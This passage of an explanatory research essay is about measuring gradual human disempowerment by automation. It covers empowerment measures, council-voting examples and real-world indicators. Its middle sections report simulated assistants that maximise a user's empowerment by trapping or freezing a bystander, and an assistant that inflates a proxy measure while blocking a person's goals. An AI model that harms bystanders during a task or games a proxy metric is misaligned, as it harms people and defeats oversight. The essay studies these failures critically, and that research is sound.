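| 4 | 64 of 128 | 20 of 64 | 20 of 64 | 1 bit |
| 7 | 1 of 128 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 127 | 1 bit |

Under unanimity, each member has a veto, and the council hardly ever acts unless its members agree in advance. Joint capacity doesn't reflect this, because the council can still either pass or reject a proposal. The members also don't need to coordinate to reach that capacity. If each independently voted yes about 91 per cent of the time, the proposal would pass half the time, and the votes would again carry a full bit of information about the result.

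Coleman's measure is more useful for comparing constitutions. In the United Nations Security Council, nine of the fifteen members must support a resolution, including all five permanent members if we ignore abstentions. Only 848 of the 32,768 possible voting patterns (2.6 per cent) meet that requirement. This percentage measures how demanding the rule is, not how often the Council acts. The Council adopts most of the resolutions that come to a vote, because diplomats negotiate beforehand and often withdraw drafts that would fail.

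A group's power to act also differs from its power to choose. A seven-member council that needed only one vote to act would score 127/128 on Coleman's measure, even though it could hardly refuse anything. Six members who opposed a bridge could not stop the seventh from building it. Like joint capacity, the measure does not show whether the votes reflect a decision that the group has reached.

### Empowerment in groups

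Researchers who have calculated empowerment for several agents at once have mostly calculated a separate figure for each. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv studied two agents on a grid in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007). The agents' empowerment depended on how much they interacted and how much information they shared. Each agent's freedom constrained the other, and empowerment was highest when freedom and constraint were balanced. The same researchers extended the model of an agent that senses and acts to several agents in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), and examined the effects of coordination.

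Chen and Prokopenko report that agents who each try to increase their own empowerment can begin to coordinate spontaneously, because information they share helps each of them have an effect. This is some evidence that organisation can arise without an organiser, though agents that coordinate have not necessarily formed a judgement together.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) developed a faster method and tried it on larger groups. They treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and the other agents' actions as interference. Each agent in turn finds the best way to use its actions given what the others are doing, and the calculation repeats until no agent can increase its empowerment by changing alone. The method approximates the effects of small actions as proportional to their size.

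In their smallest experiment, Shah and colleagues joined two simulated pendulums at the tips with an elastic cord. Each had a motor at its hinge, could sense only its own angle, and acted to increase its own empowerment. If one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one down through the cord. If the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could rise together, and each then had high empowerment, though generally less than a pendulum that held its partner down. When one pendulum instead acted to increase the other's empowerment, the other could stand upright even with a motor too weak to lift it alone.

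They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at a constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. With only this tendency, the flock settled on a single direction, and the agents' average empowerment over their own headings fell steadily. When each agent could also steer to protect its empowerment, the average stayed much higher, and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In another run with 100 agents, 99 acted to increase the empowerment of one leader. The leader gained power and moved against the rest, who lined up with one another.

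These results come from simple simulations and depend on what the agents can sense. Shah and colleagues note that when earlier researchers gave simulated birds a kind of vision and made them keep many future views open, the birds formed a cohesive flock that flew in one direction. So the results don't show that people who value their freedom will split into opposing camps.

They do show a problem with using individual figures to assess a group. As the flock aligned, each agent lost power over its own direction, but Shah and colleagues did not calculate joint capacity, so we can't tell what the agents could have done as a unit. The same problem arises with a united council of seven whose members always carry out what they agreed in a meeting. Every vote is seven to nil, so changing one vote makes no difference, and each member's empowerment at the moment of voting is 0 bits. It is also 0 bits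 if all seven vote yes from habit. To tell the two councils apart, a researcher would have to start the calculation earlier, at the meeting, and find out whether anything a member said there could change the result.

### What joint capacity can still reveal

Joint capacity is useful as an upper limit on a group's influence. Any real procedure for acting together, such as an election, a strike or a treaty, is one way for the group's members to combine their actions, so it can't give the group more influence than its joint capacity. If humanity's joint capacity over some outcome fell to zero, people couldn't regain influence by organising unless something else changed first. A high joint capacity is much weaker evidence of actual influence, because it includes everything people could do if they acted as one, however unlikely they are to do so.

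The arms race between the two lords, which cut each one's power from 2 bits to 1, is an example of people losing power below that limit. Acting together, they could still choose not to buy guns, and each would then keep all four of his possible projects. Counting only what gets built, they could produce 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of projects both before and after the guns arrived, so their joint capacity stayed at 4 bits while their separate powers fell from a total of 4 bits to 2. A researcher who treated the lords as one agent would therefore miss the loss of 2 bits, which a treaty could restore.

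## Testing the measures on control lost to many systems

A town council can lose control of its decisions one seat at a time, and some measures of power show no change until the last seat is lost. Suppose the council of seven, which needs four yes votes to build a bridge, can only accept or refuse contractors' proposals. The town then replaces councillors with software that always votes yes.

| Automated seats | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
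|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans' joint capacity (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One human councillor's empowerment (bits) | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Share of human vote patterns that produce a no | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Information carried by random human votes (bits) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Humans' goal-attainment power (bits) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0 |

The figures for one councillor assume that the other humans vote at random. The bottom row assumes that the humans share a goal and that each votes for it nine times in ten, with ζ = 2.

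Joint capacity depends only on whether the humans could produce both results. With three automated seats, the four remaining humans can still stop a bridge if they all vote no. That is only one of their 16 voting patterns, but it keeps joint capacity at 1 bit. When the town automates a fourth seat, the remaining humans can't stop a bridge however they vote, and joint capacity drops to 0.

A single councillor's empowerment gives no warning either, because two effects roughly cancel out until the fourth seat is automated. As the town automates more seats, she shares the decision with fewer people, but the software does more to settle it before she votes.

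The other three rows fall earlier because they reflect how hard it has become to refuse. A contractor who once had to persuade four people has to persuade only one when three seats are automated. Random human votes carry less information about the result because it is more often yes however people vote. Goal-attainment power falls because four people who want to stop a bridge must now all vote correctly, which they do only 66 per cent of the time.

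Goal-attainment power seems the most useful of these measures here. The share of voting patterns that produce a no is less useful because councillors don't vote at random, and because it leaves out residents who want every bridge built, for whom the software is an improvement. Goal-attainment power counts both the goal of blocking a bridge and the goal of building every one, though a researcher still has to find out how reliably people vote for what they want.

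### Who gained the lost bit

With four automated seats, the humans have lost their 1 bit of joint capacity, which raises the question of who has it now. Suppose someone could change one automated seat's vote while the other three kept voting yes and the humans voted at random. A no from that seat would stop the bridge only if all three humans also voted no. The seat's empowerment is therefore about 0.07 bits, roughly what each councillor had when every seat was human.

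The four automated seats have 1 bit if they are treated as a single source of action, because together they could pass any bridge by voting yes or stop it by voting no. But that figure describes what they could do if something directed them together, and nothing does if four suppliers built them separately. A seat that always votes yes also fails the causal test of agency that Kenton and colleagues proposed, because it would still vote yes if yes votes started to demolish bridges. The humans' loss of power can therefore be measured, but it is unclear who or what gained power.

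A small change to the story would give one agent control of the result. If a single company can update the software in all four seats at once, it can choose the result, and its empowerment is 1 bit. A town clerk also has 1 bit if she may word each motion as either "build the bridge" or "do not build the bridge", because the software approves whatever she writes. If the three human councillors could put forward motions, they could propose removing the software and win. Before calling the lost power dispersed, an investigator would have to check who can update the software, who writes the motions and who can remove the software.

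Now suppose that the four automated seats copy the majority of the three humans. The humans' joint capacity is 1 bit again, and half of their voting patterns produce a no. Each of the three has an empowerment of 0.19 bits, more than twice what a councillor had at the start. By these figures the remaining humans have gained from automation, but the figures hold only as long as the software keeps copying them, and an ordinary update could take away all of their measured power. They are like the slave with the kindly master, except that there may be no master whose mood they can watch.

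### Many choices and no way to reach a goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove how empowerment and goal-attainment power are related through *goal revelation*, the amount that an observer who watched everything that happened could learn about which goal a person was pursuing. If a woman is equally likely to want any of four things and always gets the one she wants, the observer can identify her goal from the result, so goal revelation is 2 bits.

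Goal-attainment power therefore sets a lower bound on goal revelation, as long as no course of events satisfies two goals and the observer initially considers every goal equally likely. Goal revelation can't exceed the information her actions actually carry about what happens, because her goal affects the world only through what she does. That information can't exceed her empowerment, because empowerment is calculated for the most informative actions she could take.

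None of these guarantees works in reverse. For example, a drinks machine with buttons for tea and coffee might work nine times in ten and otherwise deliver nothing. If someone swaps the wires, a customer who keeps pressing the button for the drink she wants never gets it. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can tell from a cup of coffee that she wanted tea. The customer would presumably notice and start pressing the other button, but people dealing with a large institution often can't trace a bad result to its cause so easily.

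A high empowerment figure guarantees even less. In an example from the same paper, a person has three turns and four possible goals, and an assistant decides which parts of her surroundings respond to her. The assistant can give her seven working switches but block every route to her goals. On each turn she can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible courses of events, and her empowerment is 9 bits. If the assistant instead freezes the switches and opens the routes, she can reach any one of the four goals on any of the three turns, or reach none, which makes 13 courses of events and 3.70 bits. An assistant built to maximise her empowerment would give her the switches. A hundred switches would raise her empowerment to about 20 bits without letting her reach any of her goals.

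Consumer choice can also raise measured empowerment while people lose influence over institutions. Suppose a town's streaming service expands from 1,000 films to 10,000, which adds 3.32 bits to the empowerment of anyone choosing a film. In the same year, the town's residents lose the power to decide whether their hospital stays open, which reduces their empowerment by at most 1 bit even if we treat them as one agent. Total empowerment has still gone up. This case differs from the switchboard because people want to watch films, whereas Ruiz-Serra and colleagues made their switches useless for every goal. But the example shows that a rise in empowerment is poor evidence that people have kept control of anything important.

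Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to see how often the measures disagree in worlds not designed to separate them. In every state, the person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and every outcome counted as a possible goal. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and goal-attainment power 0.274 bits. This order held in all 50,000 states, as the proof requires.

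The measures often ranked different states highest. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and the state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest goal-attainment power in 41.8 per cent. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2 per cent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. Agreement between the rankings fell as they added actions and outcomes. They also note that the design favours agreement, since it includes no useless options or swapped wires. Empowerment may therefore be a tolerable substitute for goal-attainment power in a world like that, but not in one where companies compete to offer more and more trivial choices.

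A measure that misleads an assistant when used as a target may still inform someone who only wants to know what has happened. The LessWrong forum post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests trying formal measures of this kind on disempowerment, but warns that they may not be appropriate for an AI system to maximise. The film example shows that a measure can still mislead when nobody is maximising it, though a researcher can at least check which options the total includes.

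### Helping one person at another's expense

The assistant in the switchboard example fails the person it is supposed to help. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied assistants that help one person but harm someone else. Their worlds are small grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. In the main version, the user starts trapped in a corner behind boxes that only the assistant can move. The user and the bystander each earn a reward by collecting a key and then reaching a star. They can stand on the star together, so both can succeed.

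The assistant doesn't know what the user or the bystander wants. It learns by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues estimated empowerment by simulating random moves instead of finding the most informative ones. In one layout, the assistant pushes a box into a hallway and leaves it there, which frees the user but shuts the bystander in. The user would have been equally well off if the assistant had just stepped aside. Three simpler objectives, such as maximising the number of places the user could reach, gave similar results.

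When the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. In another version, the assistant had no body, could move any box and could freeze the bystander for four time steps. It learned to freeze the bystander more and more often, though its objective didn't include the bystander.

Yang and colleagues then varied the positions of the key and the star to produce 110 versions of one layout, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. This is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because they had designed the layout around a narrow hallway. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, later work found a loss in 27 to 56 per cent of automatically generated environments. This is better evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one particular layout, although every environment is still a small grid with simulated people.

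The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues call this joint empowerment, although it adds up individual figures rather than measuring what the two people can do together. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than before. Yang and colleagues also doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, since the assistant would have to know what each could do.

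Here the user gained power and the bystander lost it, so this is not yet a case of power that nobody has. But it shows that an assistant can take power from people its instructions don't cover without seeking any for itself. If everyone in a town had such an assistant, each person would also be a bystander to everyone else's, and their losses might exceed their gains, as in the arms race between the two lords. The experiments had only one assistant each, so they didn't test whether this would happen.

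### What automation does to each input

The council example was easy to calculate because the seats, votes and results were all known. For a real society, a researcher would have to supply every input the measures require, and widespread automation affects some of these inputs much more than others.

The set of actions is the part of the measures that needs the least change. Councillors can still vote yes or no when most of their colleagues are software, and residents can still strike, complain or move away. The effects of these actions change, and the measures are meant to detect that. The main precaution is to include actions that could restore control, such as removing the software or changing its supplier. If a researcher leaves them out, a loss that people could soon reverse will look permanent.

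A researcher can specify a long enough horizon, but it is hard to use. If the researcher looks ahead only to the next vote, a council with three automated seats has a joint capacity of 1 bit, even if the town has already ordered software for a fourth. Heitzig and Potham's long-term aggregate partly fixes this. It adds up shortfalls in power over all future moments, so a system that uses it has a reason to avoid a later collapse. But it also discounts the future. At 5 per cent a year, a loss fifty years away has only 8 per cent of the weight of the same loss today. A researcher would also still have to forecast fifty years of institutional change. The proofs of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply only to goals that a person can definitely achieve within a fixed period, which excludes the goal of never losing the ability to take back control.

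Researchers must keep revising the model of people's own behaviour, because automation changes how well people pursue their goals. If AI advisers helped human councillors vote for their shared goal 99 per cent of the time instead of 90 per cent, the four humans on a council with three automated seats could stop a bridge 96 per cent of the time. Their goal-attainment power would be 0.94 bits instead of 0.52, so better coordination could make up for most of the lost seats. With a fourth automated seat, no amount of coordination would help. People's skills can also decline, as when tax inspectors stop checking returns themselves. Researchers can measure people's behaviour again, ideally with and without their AI tools. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a bound, covered in the next section, that a company could compute from usage logs.

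Drawing the agent boundary is harder, because automation moves tasks across it. If a researcher counts the four copying seats as tools of the three humans, the human side holds all seven seats and seems to have lost nothing. The same problem arises when a human councillor relies on an AI adviser. If the adviser recommends yes and no equally often and she follows it nine times in ten, its recommendations carry 0.53 bits of information about her vote. That figure is the same whether she is using a well-informed assistant or the assistant is deciding for her.

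*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* proposes a measure of *plasticity*, the reverse of empowerment, which is the extent to which an agent's observations can influence it. A researcher could use both measures to find councillors who are easy to influence and have little influence themselves. But anyone who learns from evidence is open to influence, so high plasticity alone doesn't show that someone has lost control. Publishing the results for more than one fixed boundary would make the measures usable, though it wouldn't show which boundary is right.

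A researcher could avoid choosing a list of goals by counting every possible state as a goal, but this brings the switchboard problem back. In three turns, the person with seven switches can reach 64 different arrangements of the board. If each arrangement counts as a goal, her goal-attainment power is 6 bits, ignoring discounting. With the switches frozen and the routes open, she can reach only five final situations, one for each of her goals and one for reaching none, so her power is 2.32 bits. The measure therefore gives the useless board a higher score, as empowerment did.

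A short list of important goals avoids this, but someone has to choose them. Heitzig and Potham expect it to be fairly easy to derive possible goals from what large language models have learned about people, but warn that a poor choice could lead to wishful thinking. If AI systems are already changing what people write and want, goals taken from a new model may leave out whatever people have stopped hoping for. It would be better to have people write the list before the change and keep using it alongside later lists, so that a lost goal remains visible even if nobody mentions it any more. The list would reflect the priorities of the people who wrote it, but critics could at least see what those were.

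Automation most undermines the model of how everyone else behaves. If a researcher assumes that the four automated seats vote at random when they actually always vote yes, the calculation gives the three humans a joint capacity of 0.66 bits instead of 0. The copying seats show that even an accurate model can be out of date by the next meeting.

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham suggested two repairs for an AI system that tries to preserve human power. One is to assume that people plan for the worst action the system hasn't ruled out by a binding commitment, which gives it a reason to make such commitments. A researcher could apply the same caution to the power calculation. The humans would then have their 1 bit if the copying seats were bound to keep copying. Otherwise the humans couldn't be sure of either result, because the four seats could outvote them either way. The other repair is to make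 the system assume a small chance that it will start to act at random or to minimise people's power. If the copying seats had a 5 per cent chance each year of going back to always voting yes, they would have only a 60 per cent chance of still copying after ten years.

Both repairs work best when there is one system whose commitments and faults someone can list. A society that depends on thousands of systems from competing suppliers has no such list, and one company's promise doesn't bind another. Assuming the worst of all the systems at once would put almost everyone's measured power near zero, which is too pessimistic to help anyone choose between policies. Assuming they all carry on as they do now would have missed the problem with the copying seats. A researcher could instead test one failure at a time, such as a supplier withdrawing its product or changing how it votes, and see which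 failures would leave people unable to stop a bridge.

Even with good inputs, a researcher needs a baseline. A later version of Yang and colleagues' paper measures the bystander's loss against what would have happened with a reference assistant, which is easy in a simulation because researchers can run the same grid again. They can't rerun a country without its software, so the closest substitutes are comparisons between similar towns that automated at different times, and trials in which an office switches its systems off for a week.

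## Tracking human influence over real institutions

Nobody can write down the transition probabilities of a country, so anyone who wants to know whether its people are losing influence has to rely on cruder evidence. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and the state, which capture different aspects of influence:

| Proposed indicator | Aspect of influence | How it could mislead |
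|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | How much employers need people | It also falls when landlords or shareholders take more |
| AI's share of national income | How much production needs no human work | The owners may still decide how to spend the income |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Who chooses | A board may overrule the AI often or never |
| Spending by AI systems that nobody supervises | Who controls money | One large mistake may matter more than a million small purchases |
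| Share of popular writing, music and film made mainly by people | Whose ideas spread | People may copy what AI systems recommend |
| Number and depth of relationships with AI | Whom people listen to | A lonely person may gain confidence and see more friends |
| Complexity of laws | Whether citizens can follow the rules | A short law can give officials unlimited discretion |
| Use of AI in courts, policymaking and policing | Whether the state needs people who could refuse orders | Software may only be filing the paperwork |
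| Effect of votes and other democratic methods on policy | Whether people can change results | Policy may follow opinion because leaders shaped the opinion |

Most of these indicators track who does the work or makes the choice. Only the last directly tracks whether people can change what an institution does, and it is probably the hardest to measure.

Some of the other measures would need new statistics. Kulveit and colleagues want to count AI's share of income separately from labour and capital. But if software drafts a contract for a law firm, the client's fee ends up as wages and profits at the firm and its suppliers. Statisticians would have to decide how much of that fee to attribute to AI.

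Kulveit and colleagues also recommend watching for feedback between the three systems, for example by tracking AI's role in lobbying. If AI companies' income and lobbying both grew while AI laws weakened, that would be an early warning, though the laws could have weakened for other reasons. They leave open how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

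### What adoption figures leave out

The main objection in *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* is that many proposed measures treat all use of AI alike. Even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they could still decide what the code did.

The AI company Anthropic is close to that situation. Its paper *When AI builds itself* reports that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. For comparison, Fortune (2026) cites a study in the journal *Science* that attributed to AI about 29 per cent of the Python functions (short units of a program) from the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub.

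Adopting AI doesn't necessarily reduce people's influence over their work. Anthropic's engineers handed most of their coding to AI in little more than a year, but HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that they now direct and review the work instead of typing it. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An engineer who decides what to build and rejects bad work may have more control over the product than when she typed every line.

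She may also have less. Suppose she needs an hour to read 100 lines properly. At 200 lines a day she can read everything in two hours, but at 1,600 lines she would need sixteen. She would have to rely on automatic tests, samples or another AI reviewer, and the 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how well those checks work.

Figures for firms have the same limitation and also depend on how the question is asked. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure was 37 per cent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on the same survey, puts adoption at 18 per cent of firms, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Jeffrey Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports a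 survey of individuals in which about 41 per cent used generative AI for work.

In November 2025, the Census Bureau also changed its question from whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether they used it in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to draft emails could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December. Even with consistent wording, the survey would count this bakery in the same way as a bank that let software reject loan applications. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* looks at how far AI has spread within firms and finds that 57 per cent of adopters use it in three or fewer functions, though one of those functions could be deciding whom to hire.

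*a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests adding interviews, asking people whether they feel disempowered, and checking whether they can predict what a system will do. It also suggests sending human overseers cases they ought to reject, to test whether they rubber-stamp AI decisions. For example, researchers could slip 50 plainly wrong refusals into a loan officer's work. An officer who caught 45 would be a real check on the software, unlike one who caught 5.

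A reply to the post points out that oversight can fail even if the overseer spots the error. A bank might ignore the officer's warning for fear of legal liability, or act on it too late. A better test would therefore follow each planted error until somebody corrected it.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* examines what people use AI for, not just how many use it. It analyses 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and two work at Anthropic.

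Their definition of situational disempowerment covers distorted beliefs, inauthentic value judgements, and actions that conflict with a person's values. Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest she cares about, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

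The researchers couldn't observe people's values directly, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100 and distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild potential for each kind was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

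Actual harm was harder to detect. The researchers found signs of harm involving beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and involving actions in 0.018 per cent. These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never come back to mention it.

The rates for severe potential are uncertain for a different reason. More than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard when severe cases are so rare. If Claude wrongly rated 1 conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the reported cases. The study is better evidence that such conversations happen, and of the topics they cluster in, than of exactly how common they are.

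The study also gives a reason to be careful with self-reports. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Their ratings fell below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values, but stayed high when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Among conversations users chose to rate, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether this happened because Claude changed, its users changed, or different kinds of people left ratings.

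Even perfectly accurate rates would be little help in understanding institutions. Suppose the resident knows the facts about the forest, knows what she values and writes her own comment. By the study's definition she is fully empowered, even if the council never reads comments and approves every development. By design, the definition excludes whether her actions have any effect.

The sample also leaves out most of what an institution does with AI. It covers only consumer use of one company's product, and the researchers looked at each conversation separately. An official asking Claude for a rule to decide 10,000 benefit claims would count as one conversation, as would a teenager asking for help with a text message. Outside researchers could use such data to study different questions if companies let them. In spring 2026, Anthropic allowed three outside institutions to design and run their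 own studies of how people use Claude.

### A bound that a company could compute from its logs

Usage logs can also show whether people get what they ask for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower bound on goal revelation, which is how much events reveal about a person's goal. This bound allows one course of events to satisfy several goals, unlike their bound based on goal-attainment power.

Suppose a town replaces its front desk with software and lists eight things a resident might want, such as a parking permit or a repaired street light. For each episode, meaning one resident's dealings with the software over a fixed period, the town records which goal she was pursuing and which of the eight she got. The calculation needs two averages:

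- p, the proportion of episodes in which the resident got what she was pursuing.
- q, the probability that an episode satisfies a goal picked at random from the list. If residents get 1.5 of the eight on average, whether they wanted them or not, q is 1.5 ÷ 8, or 18.75 per cent.

The bound is the *relative entropy* between these two rates, which expresses in bits how far success under pursuit differs from success by chance:

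goal revelation ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If residents succeed 80 per cent of the time, the bound is about 1.27 bits. At 40 per cent it drops to about 0.17 bits, and at 18.75 per cent it is 0, because pursuing a goal then works no better than chance. The highest possible value is 3 bits, which occurs when every resident gets exactly what she was pursuing and nothing else on the list.

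But the bound rises again if residents do worse than chance, because an observer could then learn something about their goals from what they didn't get. If they never got what they were pursuing but still got 1.5 of the other things on average, the bound would be about 0.30 bits, higher than when they succeeded 40 per cent of the time. The town therefore has to check that p is greater than q before treating a higher figure as good news.

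The calculation also assumes that every goal is equally likely. Suppose 90 per cent of residents want a parking permit, and the software gives everyone only a permit, whatever they ask for. Residents get what they want 90 per cent of the time, q is 12.5 per cent, and the formula gives 2.25 bits even though the software ignores every request. If the town averages the success rates for the eight goals with equal weight, p is also 12.5 per cent and the bound is correctly 0.

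Reliable labels are harder to get. A resident who wants her council rent reduced may find only "explain my rent" on the menu, and the log will record a success once the software explains it. If such errors made a 40 per cent success rate look like 80 per cent, the town would report 1.27 bits instead of 0.17. The supplier that keeps the logs may also prefer the higher figure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the labels, the list of goals and the length of each episode. They intend the method for measurement, not as a target for training AI. Nobody has applied it to a whole society, which has no log of what its members were trying to achieve.

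### Whether outcomes change when people want something different

The residents who got their permits were lucky that the software gave out what they wanted. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a measure of power should count people's influence over outcomes and exclude luck. A convincing indicator would therefore have to test whether outcomes change when people want something different.

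Suppose some towns automate their planning offices. Before the change, their councils approved 60 per cent of the developments most residents supported and 20 per cent of those most residents opposed. Afterwards, the figures are 42 and 38 per cent. If most residents support half of all proposals, the overall approval rate is 40 per cent in both periods, but the difference that residents' views seem to make has fallen from 40 percentage points to 4.

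Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made a related comparison for American national policy in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each change. After allowing for the views of affluent people and interest groups, they found that the average citizen's views made almost no difference. Critics replied that affluent and middle-income Americans had agreed on most of the questions, which makes it hard to separate their influence. The study shows why researchers need a baseline from before automation, since citizens' influence might have been just as low decades ago as it is today.

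Stronger evidence comes from events that change whose wishes reach a government and little else. Brazil's paper ballots required voters to write down a candidate's name or number, and many people with little schooling cast invalid votes. In 1998, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters had electronic voting machines, which were easier to use. Thomas Fujiwara found in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015) that the machines greatly increased the number of valid votes, and that state governments then spent more on the public health care that poorer voters relied on. The change in spending shows that these voters had real influence once their votes counted.

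A town could run a smaller version of this test on its automated services. Residents could agree on several bus timetables they would accept, draw one by lot and formally request it. If the buses keep running to the old timetable whichever one they draw, the residents have no control over it, however satisfied they say they are. The random draw matters because the same AI systems might be shaping both what residents want and what the services do, so a match between the two would not be enough to show control.
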